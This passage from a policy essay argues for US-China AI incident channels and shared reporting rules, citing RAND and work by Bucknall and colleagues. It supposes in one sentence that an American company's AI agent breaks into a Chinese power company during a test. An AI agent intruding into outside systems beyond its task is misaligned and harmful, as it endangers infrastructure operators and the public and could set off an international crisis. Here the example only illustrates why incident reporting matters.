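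A channel and a dialogue do not commit either country to share an alignment technique, open its data centres or slow down. They are close to what RAND recommended in 2025, and they should spread few capabilities. A channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. For example, if an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power company during a test, Washington could explain what had happened before Beijing treated it as an attack.

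The explanation would have to be believable, and it would be more useful if it included enough technical detail for Chinese companies to check their own systems for the same fault. Bucknall and colleagues note that a reporting system also needs a common definition of an AI incident, and rules about how serious an incident must be to be reported and who should receive which information. Governments could settle those questions without disclosing how anyone trains a model.
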